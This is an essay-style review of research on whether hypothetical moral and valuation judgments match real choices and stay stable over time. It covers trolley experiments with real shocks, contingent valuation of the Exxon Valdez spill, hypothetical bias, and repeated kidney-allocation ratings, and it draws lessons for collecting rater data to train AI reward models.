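Students judged what was appropriate in the vignettes, whereas in the laboratory the researchers recorded what students did. Colman and colleagues object that the experiment therefore did not measure whether people's moral judgments change when the situation is real. A student could think it wrong to shock the single mouse but still press the button, or think it right but fail to press it.

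In another version of the orphanage experiment, Colman's team had let some participants save the five meals by clicking a switch, and others by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. More people approved of the switch than of the dragging, just as more people approve of the lever than of the push. But the researchers found no significant difference in what people actually did. People's views of what was right were still related to how they acted.

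Plunkett and Greene also think that predicting behaviour is the wrong test. In their view, trolley vignettes are useful because one person gives different answers to two cases with the same death toll, which reveals competing processes in the mind. They compare demanding that vignettes predict behaviour to criticising an optical illusion for failing to measure eyesight. Bostyn and Roets agree that vignettes can be valuable even if they do not predict behaviour, partly because people judge one another's character by their answers to them.

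Whether behaviour is the right criterion depends on how the answers will be used. An engineer predicting what human drivers will do in an emergency needs to know how people behave, but one deciding what a car should do has less reason to copy them, because people with 20 seconds to choose may panic or avoid blame. The developer of an AI system is usually closer to the second engineer. Real choices still matter to that developer, because someone in the room may notice a morally important fact that the vignette omitted. When people's real choices differ from imagined ones, researchers need to ask them why they made the real choice.

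### Two people or one

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with human victims and real shocks, testing 794 participants across two studies. The people at risk were confederates working with the researchers. Using human victims made the design more realistic, but it lost some realism because the victims were willing, which Bostyn's group had argued in 2018 would distort the dilemma.

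In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes how participants first answered a set of vignettes, including the trolley problem and one about a general who must decide whether to bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later, the participants entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third, looked that person in the eye and pressed a button on their shoulder. The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again.

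This time the vignettes did predict behaviour. The paper calls the link moderate, while Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in the article. Either description is more favourable to vignettes than the mouse result. The study also had about four times as many participants as the mouse laboratory, which gave the researchers a better chance of detecting a weak link.

The first study varied how physically close participants were to the people at risk, and this had no significant effect on their choices. In vignettes, much of the resistance to pushing the man off the bridge seems to come from the physical contact. The orphanage experiment also found that personal involvement changed people's judgments but not clearly their actions. But pressing a button on someone's shoulder is much less violent than pushing a man to his death, so answers to the footbridge vignette might still predict behaviour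 in a more violent case.

In the second round, about a third of participants changed their decision. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on 438 participants, put the figure at 35%. Bostyn adds that a person's first decision did not predict the second. This is compatible with two-thirds of participants keeping their first choice. If about 79% of the choices in each round were for the same option and the rounds were otherwise unrelated, a third of participants would switch.

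The switching also differs from the instability raters sometimes show when they answer identical vignettes twice, because here the situation had changed by the second round. One or two of the people in the chairs had just been hurt and the rest had not. Most of those who switched did so to spread the harm fairly, and one reported deliberately doing the opposite of the first choice. A participant following the same rule in both rounds, such as "shock whoever has suffered least so far", would give different answers.

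### What the vignettes left out

A trolley vignette gives the number of people on each track and little else about them. It describes no earlier harm to them, so readers have none to even out. In the laboratory, participants also considered how the victims were placed. Some felt that pain is easier to bear in company, and one explained that the person on their own was already unlucky, while the pair "have each other." Others, including one who said that "fate has decided who was sitting where," did not want the responsibility of choosing a victim.

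These reasons support Quinlan and Cohen's complaint about scoring. Someone who leaves the shock with the pair because they can comfort each other makes the same choice as a deontologist, but for a reason based on consequences. Someone who shocks the single person in the first round and the pair in the second would look like a utilitarian at first and a deontologist minutes later. If a system were trained only on people's choices in the first round, nothing in its training data would lead it to act differently in the second.

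*What guides moral decision-making*, in PNAS Nexus, describes a smaller experiment in South Korea in which fairness also mattered. Woo-Young Ahn and colleagues asked 52 paid student volunteers to allocate harm by choosing between minimising the total and protecting whoever would be worst off. The students appeared to put fairness and the worst-off person ahead of both reducing total harm and obeying strict moral rules. The standard trolley vignette cannot distinguish this preference from rule-following, because someone protecting the worst-off person would refuse to pull the lever, and so would a deontologist.

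Researchers can also learn more about a person by observing many real choices. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recontacted 301 people who had answered trolley vignettes online four or five years earlier. This time they made 15 choices about scenarios with bags of money on the tracks, where each bag represented another participant's one-dollar bonus. Dickinson then drew one scenario at random to decide who lost a bonus. People who had always chosen the smaller loss in the old vignettes were 13 percentage points more likely to do so with real money.

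That link is surprisingly long-lasting, but only part of it is about sacrifice. In some of the 15 choices, one track was empty, so a participant could save every bonus. When Dickinson counted only the choices in which somebody had to lose a bonus, the figure fell to 7 points and was only marginally significant. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to minimise losses, so the old answers may partly have predicted who pays attention and works through the options. A lost dollar is also a small harm, and the link might be weaker or stronger if the harm were pain.

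### Virtual trolleys

Virtual reality lets researchers simulate the trolley dilemma without hurting anyone. In *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014) gave the same people dilemmas as text and as a simulation on a computer screen. Many who rejected sacrificing one person to save others in the text did it in the simulation, though this depended on which version they saw first. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) also found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person in virtual reality than in a written dilemma, and that their hearts beat faster in the virtual version.

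As in the mouse experiment, people in virtual reality acted more often than responses to the written version suggested. This agreement is some evidence that virtual reality brings people closer to their real behaviour. But participants know that nobody in the simulation can be hurt. They are also asked to act in the virtual version, but often asked what is acceptable in the written one, so part of the difference may come from the question.

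If virtual reality works because it is vivid, vividness might help explain why the orphanage experiment had the opposite result. Mice in a cage and figures on a track are in front of the participant, whereas the Ugandan children were real but far away. Perhaps seeing the five victims makes doing nothing feel worse. This is a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways. But vividness does not always help the victims. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) had people choose between money for themselves and sparing someone else from electric shocks. People were more willing to let the other person suffer when both the money and the shocks were real.

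### Votes on real neighbours

Vignettes came closest to real behaviour in a study of Swiss politics. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, then voted by secret ballot. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) tested several kinds of survey against the records of these votes.

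The researchers showed invented applicants to a representative sample of the same population. The descriptions covered the kind of facts in the leaflets, such as country of origin and education. Some respondents read a short paragraph about each applicant, while others saw the facts in a table, a format called a conjoint design. Some saw one applicant at a time and others saw two side by side. The researchers varied the facts at random so that they could measure how much each one changed an applicant's chances and compare this with its effect in the real referendums.

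The surveys did well overall, and the one that showed two applicants side by side in a table did best. On average, its estimates were within two percentage points of the effects in the real votes. If coming from a certain country had lowered support for applicants by ten points in the referendums, a typical estimate from this survey would be a drop of between eight and twelve.

The Swiss researchers showed that the same facts swayed the survey respondents and the voters as groups, which is a different kind of success from the one Bostyn's team looked for. Because the ballots were secret, they could not check whether any individual answered the survey as he or she had voted. A survey can get these group effects right even if it misjudges how many people would vote no. Similarly, imagined mouse choices could correctly show that more people press when more mice are at risk while still understating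 how many press.

The real decision was also unusually easy to reproduce in a survey. Swiss voters had read a few facts about a stranger and marked a form, and survey respondents did nearly the same with the same information. The sample came from the right population. Respondents also had no money at stake, so the survey avoided hypothetical bias about payments.

Including the right facts in a description seems to help most, but it is not enough. The students who imagined the mouse experiment read an accurate description of the cages, the timer and the button, yet they chose not to press the button twice as often as the students in the laboratory. Their description left out the pressure of being there. The ten general vignettes were even less like the real choice, since they described other victims and harms. They predicted the imagined mouse choice better than the real one, though the difference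 could be chance. Side-by-side comparison helped in Switzerland, but nobody has tested whether it would help with a frightening choice.

When a situation is new to everyone, designers cannot copy the leaflet because nobody knows yet which facts will matter. They may have to run a small real version first and ask participants for their reasons, which is how Bostyn's team learned that people cared who had already been shocked. Vignettes will suit some new situations better than others. A rater who reads two transcripts of AI agents haggling over a bicycle and picks the agent that behaved better is doing nearly what the Swiss voters did. If she has to say whether she would interrupt her own agent with 20 seconds left to save the deal, she is closer to the students who imagined the mice.

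## The price of an oil spill

Economists who put a price on environmental damage can rarely check their surveys against real ballots on the same question, as the Swiss researchers could. On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishermen could calculate the value of their lost catch. But the State of Alaska also wanted compensation on behalf of people who had never been to the Sound and might never go, but still minded what had happened to it. Economists call this a loss of passive use value. It doesn't show up in what people buy, so Alaska hired economists and survey researchers to ask people about it.

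Researchers used contingent valuation, which involves describing a change to respondents and asking what they would pay to bring it about or prevent it. It is called contingent because the value depends on the description.

### A vote that nobody would hold

Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992), in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*, drew a random sample of American households and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75%. Fewer than one household in ten had ever visited Alaska, and fewer than one in fifty had visited the Sound. However, more than half named the spill, unprompted, among the worst environmental accidents of their lifetime.

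According to *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003), the interview lasted about 40 minutes, and interviewers spent almost half of it explaining. They showed maps and photographs of the Sound and said that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that no Alaskan bird species faced extinction, and that the populations should recover within three to five years. The researchers left out pictures of oiled birds, and when two designs were equally defensible, they chose the one more likely to give a low figure.

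Respondents then heard that, without action, a similar spill was almost certain within ten years. Two Coast Guard ships could escort every tanker through the Sound to prevent accidents and contain any oil that escaped. Oil companies would pay a special tax for this, and each household would pay a one-time tax. The interviewer read out reasons other people had given for voting against the plan, such as having more important things to spend the money on. The interviewer then asked each respondent whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a certain amount, chosen at random from $10, $30, $60 and $120.

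The team asked about a fixed price instead of letting people name their own because few people ever have to put a figure on a stretch of coast, and anyone who wants to make a point can name a huge one without having to pay it. With a fixed price, if the government can make everyone pay once a plan passes, the best answer for a voter who thinks her answer might count is yes if the plan is worth the price to her and no if it isn't.

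Support was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. The interviewer also tried a second price, higher after a yes and lower after a no. Later, people who had voted yes without much conviction could change their minds. The researchers treated "not sure" as a no, fitted a curve to the answers and read off the price that half of households would accept. This median was $31, which they multiplied by the number of English-speaking households:

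$31 × 90,838,000 ≈ $2.8 billion.

The median was $31, although half of respondents accepted $60. The answers to the second price lowered the median, and a curve fitted to the first votes alone gave about $41. Carson and colleagues suspect that the second answers are too low, because someone who has just accepted $30 may think the government is wasting money when the price doubles.

Using the median instead of the mean matters more. The median is the highest price that a majority would accept, but the total that a population would pay is the mean multiplied by the number of households, and a few people with high values can raise the mean a lot. In 2003, Carson and colleagues published a deliberately low estimate of the mean. They estimated the share of households in each price range and counted every household at the bottom of its range. The result was $53.60 per household, or $4.87 billion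 in total. The roughly 9% of households that would have paid more than $250 contribute $22 of this mean. Fitting a smooth curve instead gave a mean of $79 and a total of $7.19 billion. Including the total based on the median, estimates from the same interviews differ by a factor of more than two.

Three surveys in Dayton and Toledo, Ohio, over the course of a year gave statistically indistinguishable results, and a different survey organisation got almost the same national figures two years later. Each survey used new respondents, so the results are evidence that the public's answers as a whole were stable, but they don't show whether any one person would vote the same way again. They also don't show that respondents were valuing the plan as described. Only 43% had assumed that a second spill would do about as much damage as the first, and only 40% believed the escort ships would be completely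 effective.

Exxon settled with Alaska and the federal government for $1 billion and also spent more than $2 billion on response and restoration.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

If people are really valuing the damage, they should be willing to pay more to prevent more of it. A survey that checks for this is called a test of scope, and Exxon paid for the most famous one. One of its economists had read in a newspaper that more birds died in ponds of waste oil in the middle of the country than in the Exxon Valdez spill. The ponds seemed a good subject because they were simple to explain and less emotional than the spill.

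Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed 1,205 shoppers in two malls in Georgia. The questionnaire described ducks, geese and cranes that die when they land in waste-oil ponds, and a rule that would make companies cover the ponds with wire netting. About 400 people read that the netting would save 2,000 birds a year, another 400 that it would save 20,000, and the rest that it would save 200,000. Each wrote down what their household would pay for the netting. The averages were about $80, $78 and $88. William Desvousges was surprised that the survey failed such a simple test.

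Critics of contingent valuation concluded that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. Someone who wants to feel that she has helped the birds may give $80 without caring how many birds there are. Defenders could answer that the first birds saved are worth the most, but it is hard to see why the first 2,000 would be worth $80 and the next 198,000 almost nothing.

A better reply is that shoppers who read the questionnaire carefully might have thought both losses were trivial, because it described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%. The survey also took only 10 to 12 minutes and asked people to name their own figure. One in six gave no number, and the researchers excluded 29% of all responses, including those they judged to be protests or outliers.

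Carson and colleagues argue that careful surveys pass the test, and offer some evidence from their own survey. Respondents who expected a second spill to do more damage than the first were willing to pay more to prevent it, and those who doubted the escort ships were willing to pay less. This evidence is weaker than a proper test because nobody assigned these beliefs at random. Someone who loves wild coastlines, for example, may both expect more damage and be willing to pay more.

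Researchers can get prices that vary more clearly with the amount of damage by showing each person several amounts. Kevin Boyle, a member of the Exxon-funded team, defends this approach in his foreword to the 2010 edition of the study by Desvousges and colleagues. He argues that shoppers see the alternatives side by side, so a test in which each person sees only one level of damage demands more of people than a market does. But someone who sees 2,000 and 200,000 bird deaths on the same page may give the larger number a higher price just to be consistent. Side-by-side questions can show that people think the larger loss is worse, but not that a price given for one loss alone reflects its size.

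### The panel's conditions

The dispute reached the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write federal rules for assessing damage from oil spills. NOAA appointed a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics. In its 1993 *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, the panel called the bird result "very striking" and put the burden of proof on survey designers. It would judge a survey unreliable if the answers did not respond adequately to the size of the damage.

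They recommended a random sample, in-person interviews, and a vote on a fixed payment instead of an open-ended question. Just before the vote, interviewers should remind respondents of similar undamaged places and of other ways they could use their money. Respondents should be free not to answer, and those who vote should explain their choice. The Alaska study had already done most of this.

The reminders matter because respondents usually consider one problem at a time. A household might sincerely agree to pay $50 to prevent one oil spill, but if it also paid $50 for every other possible spill, polluted river and smoggy view, the total could exceed its income. An honest answer about one programme can therefore be too high once there are others to pay for.

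The panel also wanted respondents to value the loss for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and experts to calculate the present value of the whole loss. Damage from a spill fades as nature recovers, and few people can add up a loss that shrinks every year and discount it to the present. Other surveys could divide the work this way whenever part of a question is a matter of fact or arithmetic.

Arrow and colleagues concluded that a good survey could be "the starting point" for a court, which would then hear arguments about whether the figure was too high. This was a sensible compromise, since the other available figure for passive use was zero and the panel saw no reason to think that the surveys contained no information.

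### Saying and paying

The panel expected surveys to overstate what people would pay. In a study of two Montana rivers, more people said they would give money to protect rare fish than gave when the researchers asked for cash, although the pledges and the actual gifts were similar in size. A Norwegian study found that people were willing to pay less than they had said for membership of an environmental organisation.

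Later researchers pooled such comparisons to estimate the size of this hypothetical bias. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) used 28 studies and found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual values of only 1.35, though the mean was 2.60 because a minority of studies found very large gaps. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) drew on 132 studies and again found that people overstate on average. The typical error is therefore modest, but a single survey might be one of the extreme cases.

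These ratios come from donations and from private goods, such as food or hunting permits, because a case like the Sound has no real payment to compare with the stated value. Donations are also an imperfect measure of how much people value a public good, since a person can keep her money and hope that others will pay. Part of the measured gap may therefore exist because real payments are too low, not because stated values are too high.

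Economists have tried several ways of closing the gap. The one with the strongest theoretical basis is to make the answer consequential, by giving respondents reason to believe it could affect what happens. Landry and List (2007), in *Using Ex Ante Approaches to Obtain Credible Signals for Value in Contingent Markets*, compared several kinds of vote in a field experiment. Purely hypothetical votes differed significantly from real ones, but votes with a stated chance of becoming binding did not. This supports the argument for a yes-or-no vote on a tax, but only for respondents who believe the survey might influence the government.

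Another correction is to ask people how sure they are. *Using Donation Mechanisms to Value Nonuse Benefits from Public Goods* (Champ, Bishop and colleagues, 1997) asked people whether they would donate towards removing old roads near the Grand Canyon, and then how certain they were on a scale from 1 to 10. When the researchers counted only the completely certain as donors, the hypothetical donations came close to the real ones. The Alaska team's offer to let lukewarm supporters withdraw a yes works in a similar way. The certainty cut-off is difficult to choose. Researchers who have data on real donations can find the score that reproduces them, but they can't know whether the same score would suit a case where nobody can donate.

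A simpler method is to warn participants about hypothetical bias before they vote. When Cummings and Taylor (1999) did this in *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods*, the votes resembled those of people who would actually have to pay. The economist John List also tried a warning, in sports card auctions, where it worked on ordinary collectors but not on experienced dealers.

The simplest correction is calibration, which divides the stated figure by a known ratio. This would work if the ratio were constant, but it averaged about three in one collection of studies and had a median of 1.35 in another, so the choice of divisor could more than double the answer. Arrow and colleagues doubted that any mechanical calibration was possible, and later evidence gives little reason to disagree.

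It is easy to give ratings of AI systems real consequences, because the ratings will change how a system behaves. It is harder to make raters bear the cost of their answers. A rater who says that an agent selling a bicycle should always refuse to bluff, whatever that does to the price, loses no money if the bicycle sells for less.

### Agreement without a common scale

Some of the trouble comes from asking people to answer in dollars. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, studied punitive damages, which American juries can order a company to pay as punishment on top of compensation. They gave accounts of personal injury cases to 899 Texans eligible for jury service. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, others rated how severely the company should be punished, and others set an award in dollars.

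People largely agreed about outrage and punishment, but their dollar awards were erratic. The researchers also grouped the answers at random into imaginary juries of twelve and compared how different juries judged the same cases. The correlation between juries was about 0.9 for punishment ratings and about 0.4 for dollar awards, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Averaging over twelve people was far from enough to make the awards predictable.

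A scale from 0 to 6 has fixed ends and labeled steps. Dollar awards start at zero but have no upper limit, so each juror has to decide what counts as a large award. One juror might award $100,000 in a bad case and $500,000 in a terrible one, while another awards $2 million and $10 million. Both treat the terrible case as five times worse, but the second juror's figures will dominate any average of the two. Oil-spill surveys that ask people to name a price have the same problem, which is one reason to ask people to vote on a fixed price instead.

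Labelled ratings, or comparisons, seem better than dollar penalties for learning which behaviour people think is worse. If a developer trained a reward model on dollar penalties from many raters, much of what it learned could be which raters like large numbers. But agreement among raters doesn't prove that their ratings are valid. A rating of "very bad" is also usually relative to similar cases. A rater might call an agent's rude message very bad for a bicycle sale and a chemical leak very bad for a river, without thinking them equally serious. A seven-step scale is also too coarse to distinguish well between 2,000 dead birds and 200,000. Somebody still has to say how much harm one step represents before a system can trade one kind of harm against another.

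Arrow and colleagues suggested that the government carefully value a few reference spills, from small to large, because market researchers had found that surveys predict relative demand better than absolute demand. Respondents in later surveys would only have to say whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent a reference spill, or whether the amount fell between two of them. For a situation that nobody has experienced, the reference case would have to be a similar but more familiar situation, and raters might disagree about which situations are similar.

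### The next big spill

In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and caused a much larger spill. Many of the economists behind the Alaska survey worked on a new one for the government, as did Boyle, who had been on Exxon's side the first time. Bishop, Boyle and colleagues (2017) found that households would pay an average of $153 to prevent the same damage again, or $17.2 billion nationwide (*Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets*). Respondents who read a shorter list of injuries would pay $136. The survey therefore passed the test of scope, though the longer list raised the average by only about an eighth.

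Critics had objected to the method before the result came out. The economist Jerry Hausman argued in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012) that decades of work had failed to solve hypothetical bias or insensitivity to scope. Desvousges had taken much the same view since the bird study. In *Contingent valuation* (1993), Desvousges, Gable and colleagues called the method "the wrong tool" for passive use. A 1993 article in the magazine Choices defended the method, arguing that there were principled reasons to count passive-use losses and that it would have to perform very badly to justify leaving them out.

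The two sides now argue about a stricter test. Suppose one group values half of a clean-up, another values the remaining half assuming the first is already paid for, and a third values the whole. If people have consistent preferences, the first two figures should add up to the third. Desvousges and two co-authors ran such an adding-up test in 2015 and later accused John Whitehead of a dozen mistakes in his comment on it. Whitehead (2024) accepts one of them, says that correcting it leaves his conclusions unchanged, and defends most of the others as fairly standard practice. That answers the charge of carelessness, but critics object to the standard practice itself.

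The adding-up test is stricter than checking whether the answers rise at all, because it could also catch a survey in which they rise too little. But it only compares stated figures with one another. If every group overstated its values by 50%, the parts would still add up, and the total would be 50% more than people would really pay.

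## The same kidney patients compared on different days

Researchers who repeated the Alaska survey asked new people each time, so they could not tell whether any one person would vote the same way twice. AI developers have the same problem when they ask a rater each question once and treat the answer as that rater's settled view.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked the same people the same questions on several days. They showed members of the public two invented kidney patients at a time and asked which should have priority when only one kidney was available. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. People could do up to five sessions, on average about two days apart.

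Eight features described each patient: number of dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, chance of rejecting the kidney, obesity, hours of work per week after the operation, drinks per day before diagnosis, and past violent crimes. Some of these are not medical, but *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a related interview study, reports that earlier surveys had found that the public considers dependents and criminal records morally relevant.

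The researchers recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics. To catch inattentive raters, they included choices with an obvious answer, such as a patient who would gain 15 years against one who would gain none and was certain to reject the kidney. Of the 1,227 people who passed these checks, only 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. The results cover the 404. People who return for several sessions are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, so ordinary paid raters may be less consistent than these results suggest.

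### Eight answers out of ten

Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. In one, patient A had no children, did not drink, had no criminal record and was obese. Patient B had three children, had one drink a day, had committed two violent crimes and was of normal weight. They were equal on everything else. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make raters less likely to recognise the pair.

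For each repeated comparison, a rater's response stability is

(number of times she gave her most common answer) / (number of times she saw the comparison).

A rater who finishes all five sessions sees each pair ten times. If she chooses patient A eight times, her stability is 0.8. A rater who never changes her answer scores 1, and one who splits her answers evenly scores 0.5. Erratic raters tend to score above 0.5, because one patient usually gets ahead by luck. A rater who tossed a coin for each answer would score about 0.62 on average if she finished all five sessions, and about 0.66 if she did only three, which gives six answers per pair.

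Raters deviated from their most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent on the two pairs in which nearly all the features favoured the same patient.

Departing from a usual answer 20% of the time may sound minor, but it makes any single answer a poor guide to the next. Suppose each of the rater's answers is an independent draw with an 80% chance of being A. Two of her answers agree if both are A or both are B, and the chance of that is

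0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Her answers on Monday and Friday therefore match only 68% of the time. A model that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time, which is the best any fixed prediction can do. Her agreement with herself is thus not an upper limit on a model's accuracy, because a model that has learned her usual answer predicts her better than her own previous answer does.

### Close calls

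To estimate how hard each comparison was for each rater, Keswani's team used the same formula that turns a reward model's scores into choices. They scored each patient as a weighted sum of the eight features, using the weights that best fitted the rater's answers to the comparisons that were not repeated. A comparison counted as hard for a rater if the two patients' scores were close. Raters changed their answers more often on hard comparisons. Those who took many features into account also changed their answers more often, as did those who thought for longer, though only slightly.

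Keswani and colleagues conclude from these patterns that the changes are not just random noise, but this doesn't follow. Under their own formula, the choice gets closer to 50-50 as one patient's lead over the other shrinks. So a rater whose weights stayed fixed, and whose answers changed only by chance, would also change them most often on close choices.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) had already found the same pattern in two smaller studies, which analysed 19 and 52 people. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, comparing patients described by only four or five features. They departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time on pairs where almost everyone favoured the same patient, and 10 to 15% of the time on pairs that divided people. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study answered every repeated pair the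 same way each time.

These changes do not look like careless clicking. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when their answer differed from their usual choice. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for the different answer and 9.1 seconds for the usual one.

Some raters may have used a rule that didn't favour either patient. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) models simple rules that people report using in kidney decisions, such as counting how many features favour each patient. Keswani's team designed its four harder comparisons so that each patient was ahead on the same number of features. A rater who only counted would find a tie, and could choose differently each time without changing her rule.

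### Did the raters' weights move?

Repeated pairs show whether a rater's answers change, but not whether her way of deciding does. So Keswani's team fitted a separate model to each rater's 60 answers in each session. They ran these models on 10,000 random pairs of patients to measure what they call model stability, which is how often a rater's models from two sessions chose the same patient, after allowing for agreement by chance.

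Two models, each fitted to 60 of a rater's answers, will differ somewhat even if the rater has not changed. Boerstler's team measured this effect by simulating raters who followed a fixed list of rules without error. Models of the same simulated rater in different sessions agreed on about 88% of pairs, compared with about 80% for models of the same real person and about 75% for models of two different people.

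Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 88% and 80% as evidence that people change how they decide, but random errors alone would pull the figure below 88%, and the invented raters made none. They were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. This is partly because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while the models of the same person used one session each and were therefore less accurate.

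In the 2025 study, agreement between the models fell as the time between sessions grew. This is better evidence of real drift, because purely random errors would not grow with the gap. The correlation was only −0.12, though, so most of the disagreement has little to do with the passing of a week or so.

The researchers then divided raters at the median on both measures, and found 147 people who were relatively stable in both their answers and their models and 153 who were unstable in both. They report that the feature weights in the unstable group shifted more and more over the sessions, but their measure adds each session's shift to the previous total, so it can only go up. The group's higher total is also unsurprising, because the researchers chose its members partly because their models changed.

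### Harder to predict

Unstable raters' answers are harder for a model to predict. A small neural network trained on 80% of a rater's answers and tested on the rest had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for raters who were unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on all the raters' answers together, the gap shrank to 5 points, but only because this model predicted everyone's answers less accurately. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), another study of kidney choices, also found that models of individuals beat models of groups.

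Part of the 16 points comes from inconsistency in the raters' test answers. If a rater departs from her usual answer a fifth of the time, some of the answers held back for the test will be departures too, and a network that always predicted her usual answer would be marked wrong on them. The age of the training data may also contribute. For the raters who were unstable on both measures, a network trained on one session usually did worse the more comparisons the rater had made since that session.

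Raters can be this unstable even when judging something familiar. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to a question of their own. One answer used stored information about them. Three days later, ten of these people repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer 68% of the time, as in the worked example. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called that answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

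*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 1,052 American adults answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Their two answers matched 79.5% of the time. The best AI model of these people, trained on long interviews and surveys, matched their answers 75.2% of the time. The paper uses 79.5% as its benchmark, but a good enough model could exceed it by learning what each person usually says.

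### One week later

Judgments about the trolley problem and similar dilemmas also change over time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas about killing one person to save five. About a week later, the same people judged the same dilemmas with new names for the characters. They rated each dilemma on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not". Between the two sessions, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, and those ratings moved by three and a half points on average. More than half of the people crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma.

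The 14% for the trolley answers measures how often two answers differ, whereas the 6 to 20% in the kidney study measures how often raters depart from their usual answer, so the figures are not directly comparable. If all raters were equally unstable, departing from the usual answer 6 to 20% of the time would make two kidney answers differ 11 to 32% of the time. On that assumption, the trolley answers are near the steadier end of the range. However, the trolley scale also let people choose a neutral midpoint, and another 11% of ratings moved onto or off it.

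Psychologists often summarise such studies with the correlation between the two sets of answers. Here it was 0.66, the same as in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), which tested 122 adults and took the figure as a sign of consistency. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if a study used a single dilemma to sort people into utilitarians and deontologists, about one person in seven would still get a different label a week later.

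Moral attitudes are sometimes more stable than this. Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed people's attitudes toward 19 topics and found that the more someone based an attitude on morality, the more stable it was. That stability may not help much in a new situation, because the rater has no attitude toward it yet.

### Noise, simplification and real change

A rater who picks A five times and then B five times has a response stability of 0.5, the same as a rater who alternates between A and B. A developer should treat them differently, because the first seems to have changed her mind and the second seems unable to decide.

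If a rater's answers change because of noise, asking again and taking the majority helps. A rater who says A 80% of the time will give a majority for A in three answers about 90% of the time. On a close call, where she says A only 60% of the time, the figure rises only to 65%, so the majority is least reliable where raters waver most. Taking a majority or an average also assumes that the rater has a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a rater who scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The average of 53 means nothing, because there is hardly anything in a greeting to have a view about.

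The quickest way to measure noise is to repeat a question before anyone has had time to change. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* reports a study that asked people about their life values, which normally change over years, and asked again within minutes. How much people contradicted themselves depended partly on the format of the question. Keswani's team could make a similar check by comparing the two answers from the same session with answers from different days, but their stability score combines all the repeats.

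Asking several people once is easier than asking one person several times, but it doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are each inconsistent. In one of Boerstler's pairs, individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time, although only 53% of all answers favoured patient A. Most of the split was therefore between people, and collecting more answers would not have removed it.

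A developer can also keep the uncertainty by training the model to predict that this rater picks A 80% of the time. The usual reward model does this in a way, but it treats the 80% as strength of preference and scores A about 1.4 points higher. It would give the same scores for a rater who slightly prefers A and for one who strongly prefers A but misreads every fifth question. Asking the rater how sure she is could help distinguish these cases. She may also be indifferent, and then switching is consistent with her views. Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients will not be indifferent, so a system needs a way to detect when a rater has no preference and a rule for what to do then.

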